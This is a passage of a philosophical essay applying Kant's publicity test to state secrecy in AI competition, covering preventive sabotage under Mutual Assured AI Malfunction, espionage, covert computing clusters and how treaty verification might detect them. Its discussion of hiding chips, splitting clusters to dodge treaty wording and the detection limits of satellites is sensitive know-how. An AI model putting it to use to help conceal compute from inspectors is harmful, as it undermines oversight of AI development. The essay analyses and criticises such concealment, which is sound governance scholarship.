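But real opposition is almost never universal. Arden's plan to rule its neighbours might please many people in Arden and any ally that expected to share the spoils. If we count actual people, the requirement excuses the president as well as the police. If we count only the ideal public, we learn nothing from the fact that the neighbours would defeat the plan.

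### Luban's repair

Luban suggests a way to keep the neighbours' resistance as evidence without counting the mafia's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, if publicity would frustrate a maxim, that is a sign of injustice only if the cause of the frustration rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The test then depends on why people would resist, and no longer on whether everybody would.

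The mafiosi hide because they want to keep extorting money and stay out of prison. These are not morally good reasons, so the fact that the mafiosi would defeat the raid doesn't count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a real audience that distrusts a doctrine merely because it prefers simple or undemanding ones. That distrust doesn't count against the doctrine either.

The repair depends on the plan as well as on who resists it. Suppose the police intend to shoot the mafiosi on sight instead of arresting them. If they announced this, the mafiosi would hide just as before, but now with good reason, because even a murderer is entitled to a trial. Their resistance would be a sign of injustice, and the shopkeepers ought to agree with them.

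This example also shows that we should ask what reasons people have for resisting, not only what motivates them. A hardened gangster may hide from habit and never think about his right to a trial, but the plan to shoot him is just as unjust. Luban's condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia words it, could mean either the reasons people have or the motives they act on, but it works better if it means reasons.

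Some Kantians would resist the idea that we may hide things from wrongdoers. Christine Korsgaard argues that we may sometimes sidestep the moral law in the face of evil, but *Making the Ideal Real* replies that we should deal with evil through publicity, and that being open about our maxims makes moral progress possible. This view is more plausible for principles than for particular operations. The police can openly admit that they use informers, even if that puts them at some disadvantage, but naming the informers would get people killed.

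### Why rivals would resist

Arden's two neighbours are Belmark, a large country with an ambitious AI programme, and Tarn, a small country with none. If we use Luban's repair to judge Arden's secrecy, we have to ask what grounds each neighbour would have for wrecking Arden's programme.

Suppose first that Arden wants only to stop missiles, and that Belmark plans to threaten it with missiles next year. If Belmark learned of the programme, it would bomb the mine so that it could still carry out its threat. Belmark is in the same position as the mafia, and its resistance is no evidence that Arden is doing wrong. Arden can hide the mine without wronging Belmark.

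Suppose instead that Arden's president wants to dictate terms to both neighbours. Tarn would refuse to sell Arden any more cooling equipment because it doesn't want to take orders. This is a morally good ground, so the resulting defeat counts against the plan. Belmark would resist too, but partly because it would like to dictate terms itself. That ambition is no better than Arden's, but Belmark's people would still be right to object to being ruled from abroad, because a state doesn't lose its claim to independence when its government wants to dominate another. Belmark's grounds are therefore mixed, but the phrase "at least in part" means that one good ground is enough.

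It is hard to tell from outside whether a rival fears being dominated or wants to dominate, but its actions are one clue. A frightened state would mostly try to stop the system from being used against it, whereas a state that wanted the system for itself would try to steal it. In Kant's example of the large state and the small one, the other powers dispute the prey, which is closer to stealing. Another clue is what the rival would settle for. If Arden offered Belmark limits on what both could build, and Belmark could check that Arden was keeping to them, a frightened Belmark should be interested. An ambitious Belmark would prefer to keep racing, though it might accept the offer and cheat.

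The hardest case for the repair is an innocent plan that people reasonably fear. Suppose again that Arden wants only to stop missiles, but Belmark can't distinguish the system from one that would leave it defenceless. If Belmark learned of the mine, it would attack out of a sincere and reasonable fear of subjection. Patell and Guest worry about something like this when they discuss rivals who take extreme action against a threat that doesn't exist. Belmark would be defeating the plan on morally good grounds, which by Luban's condition looks like a sign of injustice, even though Arden intends none.

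Arden could answer that the test asks what would happen if it published its maxim, and that a Belmark that knew the maxim would have nothing to fear. This is a good answer if Belmark would believe the maxim and expect Arden to stick to it. But Belmark might believe the maxim and still worry that the next president would use the system differently. It would then be objecting to the risk that Arden is imposing on it. That seems a fair complaint, though much less serious than one about planned domination, and Arden could meet it by limiting the system in ways that would also bind the next president. So the repaired test's answer isn't quite wrong here, because it indicates that Arden owes Belmark something without showing that the whole programme is unjust.

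### The prior judgement about justice

Luban's repair requires us to know what people are entitled to before we can tell whether they have good grounds for resisting a plan. We dismiss the mafia's resistance because we already think extortion is wrong, and accept Tarn's because we already think states shouldn't take orders from their neighbours. Kant promised an experiment of pure reason that would expose a false claim of right at once, but with the repair we have to supply much of the answer ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar question about whether richer interpretations of "publicity" can add to the test without losing its value as an independent check on maxims.

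The alternatives have the same problem. Davis, quoted on this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought the only public that could serve as Kant's standard was made up of rational people whose sole demand is respect for everyone's rights. Such people would reject unjust maxims, but only because he has defined them as people who care about rights. The political theorist Michael Walzer similarly questioned why the speakers in an ideal conversation need to talk once a philosopher has designed them carefully enough. One might also ask why ideal judges need a maxim to be published when they could simply consider whether it is just.

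The repaired test still has some use, even though it starts with a view about justice, because the judgement it requires is usually easier than the one we want to reach with it. It is hard to say whether Arden may seek decisive advantage when Belmark is doing the same, but most people would agree that Tarn has a good reason not to want Arden to dictate its laws, even if they disagreed about nearly everything else in international politics. Officials who apply the test also have to imagine who would try to stop them and what those people would say, which they might otherwise avoid.

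More worryingly, the repair gives officials a new excuse. Luban's version lets them dismiss the people who would defeat their plan by calling them wicked, which Kant's original formula did not allow, and governments usually have a low opinion of their rivals. Arden's ministry could describe Belmark as a gang of criminals and its own critics at home as Belmark's dupes, then conclude that nobody with good grounds would object. An American government could use Aschenbrenner's warnings about a Chinese world tyranny in the same way, whether or not he is right about China.

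But if he is right, this excuses much less than it appears to. Even if Arden owes Belmark no explanation, it still owes one to Tarn and to its own citizens, who have done nothing to forfeit it. In practice Arden can't tell them anything without Belmark hearing it, so keeping a secret from Belmark means keeping it from everyone. That is acceptable if Arden conceals only the location of the mine, since Tarn has no use for that information. If Arden also conceals a plan to rule its neighbours, Tarn loses its chance to withhold the cooling equipment while doing so could still make a difference.

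The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that there is no intrinsic connection between self-defeat and injustice, and that in most cases the test leaves it rather undefined which maxims are unjust. The first point is correct. The second is too pessimistic about plans for domination, where the victims' grounds for resisting are obvious. It is fair about plans that merely frighten people, because the verdict then depends on whose fears are reasonable. A court or the review committee could decide that inside Arden, but there may be nobody with the authority to decide it between Arden and Belmark.

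## Whether the test binds states that share no law: sabotage, preventive attack and spying

Arden and Belmark have no court above them, and Kant knew that real states had none either. He therefore restricts his test when he moves in Appendix II from law within a state to law between states. He says we can speak of a law of nations only where a lawful condition already exists, meaning that some common public law settles the parties' rights. Elsewhere there is only private law, and each state acts on its own view of what it is entitled to. He adds that the test is easy to apply between states, but only if they have made a compact to keep the peace among themselves and with others, and not to make conquests.

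A government secretly seeking dominance through AI could use this condition as a defence, arguing that it shares no law with its rivals, so Kant's test doesn't apply to what it does to them.

### The compact Kant asked for

Kant's proposal, as Pauline Kleingeld describes it in *Kant's theory of peace*, is a voluntary league that promotes peace. He doesn't ask for a world government. He thought the league could only hold back hostilities that might break out at any time, as Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez (2025) point out in *Kant's Spies*. So a treaty that nobody can enforce might still meet his condition.

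The United Nations Charter seems to be such a treaty. Its members, including the United States, China and Russia, have publicly promised to settle their disputes peacefully and not to threaten or use force against any state's territory or political independence. Each of these three can veto enforcement against itself, but this weakens the Charter's standing as a Kantian compact less than it might seem to, because Kant's league doesn't rest on coercion. A stronger objection is that members keep breaking their promise, and a compact that its strongest members ignore whenever it suits them may not settle anyone's rights.

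The Charter also has no provisions specific to AI. The same powers have treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, but the United States and China have no binding agreement that limits how powerful an AI system either may build. Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers spent decades developing procedures to manage the risk of nuclear war, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than humans.

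Today's rivals therefore share some law about attacking each other but almost none about overtaking each other in AI. Arden could train its model for years without breaking a rule, but if Belmark bombed Arden's salt mine, it would be using force, and the UN Charter allows self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs".

This gap doesn't help a government that plans to dictate terms to everybody. The Charter protects political independence, which such a plan would end, so the states concerned already share a law against it. The gap matters more in milder cases, such as how large a lead a state may keep or what it has to tell its rivals, where states have no publicly announced general will to consult.

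Even if the Charter doesn't count as a lawful condition, the officials still share public law with their own citizens, so lawlessness between states doesn't excuse hiding a bid from voters. Kant also doesn't allow states to remain in a lawless condition. He says that all politics must aim to establish a peaceful federation as far as possible, and that without this aim political cleverness is folly and "veiled injustice". A government that cites the absence of law should therefore expect to be asked what it is doing to establish law.

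### The strong neighbour

One of Kant's examples in Appendix II closely resembles current arguments about stopping a rival's AI programme. A state has grown so powerful that its weaker neighbours are anxious. Kant asks whether they may assume that it will oppress them because it can, and whether this entitles them to attack it together before it has injured them. Such an attack is preventive because it responds to a danger that may come later, unlike a pre-emptive attack on an enemy who is about to strike.

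Kant supposes that the lesser powers announce this maxim. The great power would then strike first, and they would suffer the evil they feared sooner and more certainly. Their alliance wouldn't save them from a power that knows how to divide and rule. Publishing the maxim would defeat its purpose, so the maxim is unjust.

Publication does more damage here than in Kant's example of the large state that wants to annex a small one, because the anxious neighbours may lose their own land, while the large state only fails to gain more.

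In this example Kant mentions only the great power's reaction to the plan, and other states might be delighted to see that power weakened. But states that act on the maxim "We will attack any neighbour that grows strong enough to worry us" threaten every state that prospers, and each ally could become the next target if it prospers too. Impartial people would therefore have good grounds to resist the maxim, which is what Luban's version of the test requires. It is less clear that publicity would defeat the plan, since an alliance strong enough to win after giving notice could publish its maxim without fear.

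Kant returns to this reasoning when he accuses politicians of Jesuit casuistry. The casuists' doctrine of probabilism allowed a person to act on an opinion with some respectable support, even if the opposite opinion was more likely to be true. Politicians do something similar, he says, when they invent hostile intentions for others, or treat the likelihood that a peaceful state will gain superior power as a legal ground for destroying it. They guess that a neighbour may become stronger, guess again that it would then turn on them, and treat it as if it had already acted against them.

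In Kant's example of preventive attack, the great power's growth is no secret, since it is what frightens the neighbours. The maxim they can't publish is their plan to attack. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez get this wrong at one point, writing that the maxim to be hidden is "to increase combat strength". Their article gets it right later, where it says that Kant opposed such attacks because announcing them would bring the trouble on faster.

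The slip matters a great deal for AI. Kant's actual text implies that the frightened rivals who plan to destroy a state's data centres are at fault, rather than the state that quietly accumulates chips. The case against a state that wants to dominate has to rest on Kant's example of annexation instead.

### The opposite verdict in the *Metaphysics of Morals*

Two years later, Kant seemed to take the opposite view. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that in the state of nature, a menacing increase in one state's power wrongs a weaker state before the stronger one has done anything, and that "an attack by the lesser power is indeed legitimate". He uses the same Latin phrase, *potentia tremenda*, for the threatening power in both works. He also bases a right to a balance of power among neighbouring states on this argument.

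Brian Orend, in *Kant's Just War Theory*, takes passages like this as evidence that Kant had a theory of just war. According to Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez, he thinks Kant gives states a right of self-defence that includes a right of "anticipatory attack". Orend defends self-defence with the categorical imperative, since every rational agent could accept a maxim of using the force necessary against aggression that violates rights. This argument works well against an invasion. But a neighbour that has merely grown hasn't committed aggression, so the argument covers Kant's lesser power only if growth is itself a wrong, and that claim needs explaining.

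Howard Williams thinks Kant does not belong in the just war tradition. According to Harry van der Linden's review of *Kant and the End of War*, Williams explains the disagreement by saying that Kant only appears to support just war in the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of the *Metaphysics*. On Williams's reading, Kant gives no state a right to attack a hostile neighbour that hasn't yet violated its rights. This fits the 1795 essay much better than Orend's reading does, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "legitimate".

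Kant may have changed his mind, but the idea behind the later passage is already in the earlier essay. In a footnote there, he writes that a neighbour who shares no law with me wrongs me by being in that condition, even if he does nothing, and that I may compel him either to enter a common lawful condition with me or to leave my neighbourhood. So in 1795 Kant held both that lawless neighbours threaten each other by their mere presence and that the lesser powers may not attack.

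Kant's remarks about individuals suggest how both could be true. He writes in the *Metaphysics* that people who are determined to remain without law do each other no wrong when they fight, but do wrong in the highest degree by choosing to remain that way. He had judged rebellion in much the same terms, holding that a deposed tyrant suffers no injustice although the rebels act very wrongly. If the same holds for states, "legitimate in the state of nature" means only that the great power can't complain of being wronged, because it shared no law with its attackers. The attackers may still be acting unjustly, since they help keep everybody in a condition that everybody ought to leave.

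The political theorist Elisabeth Ellis's notion of "provisional right" fits this reading. As Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez explain it, Kant tolerates some arrangements that conflict with right, as long as they leave open the possibility of a lawful condition later. A right of prevention would then be provisional. It would lapse once the great power offered to put its forces under common rules that others could check, because an attack after that would block the lawful condition instead of making up for its absence.

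This reading is partly a reconstruction, and it is harder to defend because Kant says in the 1795 essay that states already have their own laws at home and so have outgrown being forced into a wider legal order. But it usefully implies that a government can't use the *Metaphysics* to justify attacking a rival's AI programme while refusing to discuss limits that would apply to both.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

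In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would soon be in the position of Kant's lesser powers. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everybody. Rivals that want to survive will therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat may be enough to keep any state from making the attempt. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

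*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Its precedents are American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that states are willing to sabotage dangerous projects, but they are poor evidence that an announced threat would make a rival give one up, since the saboteurs kept those operations secret until they had carried them out.

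The comparison with nuclear deterrence also caused some confusion, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) tried to clear up in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts a rival's project before any attack, when it sees the project as an imminent threat. In Kant's terms, this is much closer to the plan of the lesser powers than to self-defence against an invader, although it is limited to threats the state sees as imminent.

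*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the research group IAPS, separates a prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China will threaten sabotage and the United States will back down. The recommendation is that both countries should increase their capabilities slowly and together under the continuing threat of sabotage. Kant's test applies only to the recommendation, because a prediction isn't a maxim that anybody acts on.

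### Publishing the threat

No author applies Kant's test to MAIM, but a fair wording of its maxim is: "If another state's AI project is about to put us at its mercy, we will damage the project first, starting with mild measures and going as far as we must." The lesser powers in Kant's example had to hide their maxim from their target, whereas a state that wants to deter its rivals needs them to know its maxim. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* suggests that the threat of intervention alone might be sufficient. Whether needing publicity makes such a threat right is a question for Kant's affirmative principle. For the negative test, we need only ask whether publishing the maxim would bring on what the threat is meant to prevent.

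A state that read the threat could race faster to finish before anyone stopped it, hide its computers, or attack the foreign units preparing the sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, adds that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects grew resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, because states could then threaten only missile strikes.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They say states will spy on each other's laboratories and prepare attacks on them whether or not anyone writes a doctrine, and that rivals at least know what to expect if a state announces its ladder of responses. They also think a threatened state couldn't protect itself quickly, because data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and hardening a project would take time and money that its owner needs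 for research.

This answer is good where the two sides are roughly equal. Kant's great power could respond to an announcement by attacking immediately, but a modern one can neither move its data centres underground quickly nor safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The answer is much weaker for states that have fallen behind. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' work. So whether MAIM's maxim passes the publicity test depends on the balance of power. Kant's test already had this weakness within a state, where a strong ruler can announce a threat that a weak one has to hide.

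Another group of critics doubts that anyone could state the threat clearly enough for it to count as public. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while no such event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, similarly argues that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough. David Abecassis worries that the last stage of development might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react.

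Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They think this stage would take months or years. But they say deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words like "reasonable."

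The comparison with law overlooks the role of the judge. A motorist who doesn't know what counts as reasonable care can argue about it afterwards before someone who is neither the victim nor the police. If Belmark wrecks Arden's training run because the run looked unreasonable, no such judge will hear Arden's side. A vague threat therefore has some of the faults of Arden's blanket wording, "whatever our security requires", because the saboteur can decide after the fact what the threat covered. Hendrycks and Khoja see part of the problem. They concede that a bare threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone, and they want continuing talks to make the lines clearer.

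### Defence or suspicion

Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They say the state that pursues total dominance is the coercive one, and the saboteur is only trying to keep some balance of power. In their view, building superintelligence could therefore count as an act of war.

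If the project really does aim at dominance, they are right, and the saboteur is like Tarn refusing to sell cooling equipment to a neighbour that wants to rule it. But their argument applies whatever the builder's aim. They say that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use superintelligence peacefully, and that powerful states should be expected to see any rival's sole possession of it as an imminent threat to their existence. This infers "it will" from "it can", which Kant refused to do, and it would justify attacking a peaceful builder as readily as one that seeks dominance.

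The danger that the builder will lose control of its system gives rivals a better ground. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that this danger would alarm even allies. A rival can object to it without assuming that the builder is hostile. If my neighbour fills our shared cellar with gunpowder, I can complain without supposing that he wants to kill me. But whether I may flood the cellar at night depends on how likely an explosion is and whether he would listen if I asked him to stop. Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control over AI is, so a saboteur who relied on this ground would still be acting on a probability, though not on a guess about anybody's motives.

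Secrecy returns when the threat fails and the sabotage begins. A state could hide the date and method of an attack on a rival's data centre under a published rule, as the police do with raids. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. A state that publishes a threat, acts on it and then denies the act comes close to following a precept Kant mocked in Appendix I, that a statesman should deny whatever he has done. The victim would have nobody to ask for reasons and no chance to show that its project was harmless. It might also blame the wrong country. To keep within a public rule, the saboteur would have to acknowledge the act at some point, even if only to the victim.

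Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, objects to talking about AI this way at all. He argues that if influential people treat it as certain that security agencies will take over AI, companies, lobbyists and officials adjust to the prediction and help make it true. Governments can then dismiss outside experts because they haven't seen the secret systems, and take important decisions out of public view. His evidence that America was in no hurry to do this dates from early 2025, and the Pentagon has since put leading companies' models on its classified networks. This fits his warning, but it would also have happened if the models had simply become useful to soldiers.

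Hendrycks and Khoja hope their version of MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to something more stable, rather than stop superintelligence for ever. They say the threats could be worth making even if a determined state raced on, because they would slow that state down and raise its costs. They also want the arrangement to include transparency and verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping an agreement. Wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt, they argue, unless somebody can detect cheating and stop it.

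Kant would probably have found this the most acceptable part of the proposal, because a state that threatens a rival's project to bring both sides under rules that each can check is at least trying to leave the lawless condition. It still goes further than Kant allows if it uses force to do so. A state that makes the same threats but rejects an offer of mutual inspection loses this justification, and its maxim becomes hard to tell from that of the lesser powers.

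### Kant on spies

States can't threaten each other's AI projects without knowing something about them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists visibility and the ability to carry out sabotage as conditions for a stable standoff. Governments would get some of that knowledge from spies, whose use Kant condemned. The sixth preliminary article of the 1795 essay forbids a state at war to do anything that would make trust impossible in a later peace, such as employing assassins and poisoners or inciting treason. He counts spying among these "infernal arts" because it exploits other people's dishonesty and because states used to it would continue in peacetime. The *Metaphysics* forbids a state to use its own subjects as spies even in self-defence, since this would make them unfit to be citizens.

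The ban covers states already at war with each other, so a government isn't exempt because it shares no law with its enemy. Kant means the ban to protect the chance that the two states will share law later.

Most writers who notice Kant's ban on spying trace it to his ethics of lying. Toni Erskine, for example, treats the argument about trust as secondary. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez think trust is central to the ban, and they show how far Kant departed from his predecessors. Grotius, the Dutch jurist, held that the general consent of nations permits spies. Hobbes compared rulers without spies to spiders that can't feel the threads of their webs. Frederick the Great, Kant's king, wrote a chapter on spies in 1748. He said that if no other source was available, one could send a disguised agent into the enemy camp with a prosperous citizen and threaten to beat the citizen's wife and children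 if he didn't bring the agent back. He reported having done this successfully.

Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez agree with Kant about Frederick but defend spying for self-defence. They argue that a right to defend oneself is nearly useless if one may not find out whether an attack is coming. A state also can't promise to spy only when it is under threat, because it spies to learn whether it is. If a neighbour is arming quickly and won't explain why, a spy might discover that it has no plans to attack. That could prevent the kind of war Kant's lesser powers were considering.

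They also argue that spying can support trust, whereas Kant thought it destroyed trust. Their best example is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's means of monitoring. In another example, the double agent George Blake told Moscow that the British were planning to tap telephone lines in Soviet-controlled Berlin. They say that the taps, together with Soviet knowledge of them, reassured both sides that no attack was imminent.

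The arms talks support a narrower conclusion than the article draws. Both sides knew about the monitoring and consented to it, which makes it closer to verification than to spying. The Blake case involves spies, but the benefit was accidental because Britain didn't choose to have a traitor in its service, and nobody could have adopted the arrangement as a policy.

The article also concedes too much when it says that spying would be the first of the infernal arts to fail the publicity test, because secrecy is essential to it. A spy has to hide his name and mission, but his government could publish the rule "We try to find out whether other states are preparing to attack us, and we expect them to do the same", and spying would go on much as before. Raphael Bitton, whom Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez cite, argues that states choosing rules in a fair hypothetical contract would allow espionage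 as a way of enforcing a duty to be open about strategic intentions. Frederick's method, by contrast, fails because no citizen with a family would accept it.

Kant's remark about exploiting dishonesty still separates some ways of spying on AI projects from others. Satellite photographs of a suspected data centre's cooling towers may be the easiest way to detect hidden computing power, and taking them doesn't induce anyone to betray a trust. Paying an engineer to copy a rival laboratory's files does, and governments that recruit many such people give laboratories a reason to distrust every employee with relatives abroad.

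Unlike photographing missile silos, breaking into a rival's network to see what an AI model can do often puts an agency in a position to damage the model as well. Hendrycks and Khoja treat spying on rival projects and preparing attacks against their data centres as routine work for a country's intelligence and cyber services. If Belmark found Arden's software inside its training system, it couldn't easily tell whether Arden meant to reassure itself or to wreck the project, and Arden's published rule about defensive spying wouldn't help much.

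## Hidden computing power and the effects of disclosing it

Belmark would have less reason to break into Arden's training system if it already knew how many AI chips Arden had, but Arden may prefer not to tell it. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a state that wants to hide an AI programme has to hide its computing power. Covert compute means chips or data centres that a state or company hides from rivals, inspectors or its own public. Whether hiding them passes Kant's test depends largely on whether the owner has promised not to hide them.

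### Covert compute without an agreement

Suppose Arden has signed no agreements about AI. It can publish the rule "We don't say where our chips are, because an enemy could destroy them", just as it can publish a rule about hiding submarines. It can probably also publish "We don't say how many we have", since a rival that knew the total could work out how much it had to destroy. Belmark would dislike both rules, but it keeps similar secrets and would have trouble objecting on principle.

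Now suppose Arden tells Belmark that it has given up on large models, and hides its chips so that Belmark will slow down while Arden finishes a system for disabling Belmark's weapons. Arden couldn't publish this plan without defeating it, because Belmark would immediately speed up again and Tarn would have good reason to help Belmark. Arden may be hiding the same chips in the same mine as before, so a spy who found them could not tell from the chips alone which rule Arden was following.

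Smuggling is harder to judge. The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A Chinese buyer's maxim might be "We will buy through front companies, because the American government would block the sale if it knew." Publishing this maxim would defeat it, but whether the American government would have good grounds for blocking the sale depends on whether its controls are just. Chinese officials could say that the controls only keep China weak, and no court can settle the dispute between the two governments. An American dealer who sells the chips can't use this defence, because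 he and the people he is deceiving live under the same public law.

### Covert compute under an agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They have drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Within 120 days, each party would have to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to declare anything. Leaving such a cluster undeclared, or hiding one from other states' satellites, would violate the treaty. The drafters concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

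Suppose Arden signs a treaty like this one and keeps 5,000 chips in the salt mine in case Belmark cheats. This resembles the secret reservation that Kant condemns in his first preliminary article. Kant calls that article a strict law, which holds in all circumstances and requires states to end the practice immediately. He gives states more time to comply with other articles, such as the one abolishing standing armies. By analogy, Arden could take years to reduce its declared chips but would have to give up the hidden ones immediately.

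The parallel isn't exact, because Kant was thinking of old claims that an exhausted ruler keeps quiet about until a better opportunity, whereas Arden is hiding a computing cluster. But the 5,000 chips would let Arden resume the competition that the treaty was supposed to end, and they give it an advantage only while the others think the competition has ended.

Arden will say that it is only being careful. But if it announced that it would sign and keep a reserve in case others cheat, the others would keep reserves too, and the limits would have little effect. Arden could get the same protection honestly by proposing that every party keep a declared reserve of a fixed size.

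A state may sign a treaty honestly and later change its mind. Kant argues that a ruler who announced he would break promises to save his state would find no allies. However, states do join treaties that allow withdrawal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The clause is public, and a state that uses it breaks no promise.

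A state could not publish a plan to leave an agreement secretly while the others kept restraining themselves without defeating the plan. A defender of necessity would reply that notice gives rivals time to respond, which might be fatal to a state in real danger. That is a serious drawback, but the other parties accepted limits partly because they expected to have that time. So a covert exit fails the test much more clearly than leaving itself does.

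A state can also break a treaty by stretching its words. Kant gives the example of politicians who distinguish between the status quo in fact and the status quo in law, so that they can later invoke whichever suits them. A state might do the same with the word "cluster" in an AI treaty. If the text limited only "large facilities", Arden could put sixteen chips in each of a hundred buildings, link the buildings with fast cables and claim to be complying. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by counting chips as one cluster if they share a site, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second or are networked to work together. They also forbid splitting up a cluster to avoid the definition.

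Vague wording can be honest. The draft leaves many definitions to later annexes because its drafters expect the technology to change. Negotiators can openly say that they left a term undefined because nobody yet knows how to define it, but they can't openly say that they asked for a word because it will let them build what the other side thinks they have given up.

### What others could find

The test can show that Arden's hidden cluster is wrong, but Belmark also needs to know whether it could find one. It could hardly miss a very large one. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the figure at about 150 megawatts, or perhaps 200 with newer chips. A site using this much power normally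 needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in commercial satellite images. A state might instead generate the power on site, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

Some people have suggested hiding a cluster on the seabed. Teague and colleagues think the cooling and power supply would be feasible but that engineers would struggle to reach the machines. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions stopped training 419 times in 54 days. Only a rich state that cared more about concealment than cost could handle such interruptions underwater, and other states might well notice it building the pods and laying the cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is more likely to hide a cluster underground or disguise it as some other industry.

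Smaller clusters are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues agree that clusters of 10,000 chips are detectable, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find.

A cluster too small for satellites to find could still be used to break the treaty. By their calculation, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about twelve days. One violation would be unlikely to give anybody a decisive advantage, because they deliberately set the limit slightly below the training scale of models near the 2025 frontier.

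The clusters that need to be detected are also getting smaller. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, training that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the size that satellites begin to miss. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding hidden capacity would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

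Another approach is to count the advanced chips and trace where they went, since a few companies make almost all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and Epoch had found the buildings for only about 15 per cent of the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its database's coverage at 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The two figures measure different things, and both come from work that relies mostly on public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably find more. Most of the unexplained chips probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide, but a state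 would need only a tiny fraction of them to build a hidden cluster of 10,000.

The passage of time partly helps inspectors. If they tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden cluster would be limited to the chips it had when the treaty began, and AI chips usually last only a few years.

People may be harder to hide than machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and that a few hundred of them may be critical to frontier work. A foreign agency could notice if fifty of them disappeared from public life in the same month. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and the people close to them, and using financial records to detect hiring and chip rentals. It also suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge the host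 country has accepted.

Splitting the work among many small sites might hide it from satellites, but it would involve more people, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, and any of them might talk. Many Manhattan Project workers, however, had nothing to report because they didn't know what they were making. Scher and colleagues want asylum for whistleblowers and their families, but admit that secret work may still be hard to detect, particularly inside military sites.

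A worse weakness of the draft treaty is that a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours only if the treaty's Executive Council approved the inspection unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Others would learn something from the refusal but would still not know what was in the building.

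### What a clean search proves

How much a state should be reassured by a search that finds nothing depends on how good the search is. Suppose Belmark thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Arden has a hidden cluster, then searches and finds nothing. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm and would find a hidden cluster 80 per cent of the time. Out of a thousand states like Arden, a hundred would have hidden clusters, and the search would miss twenty of them. It would also find nothing in the nine hundred states without one. The chance that Arden has a hidden cluster is then 20 in 920, or about 2 per cent.

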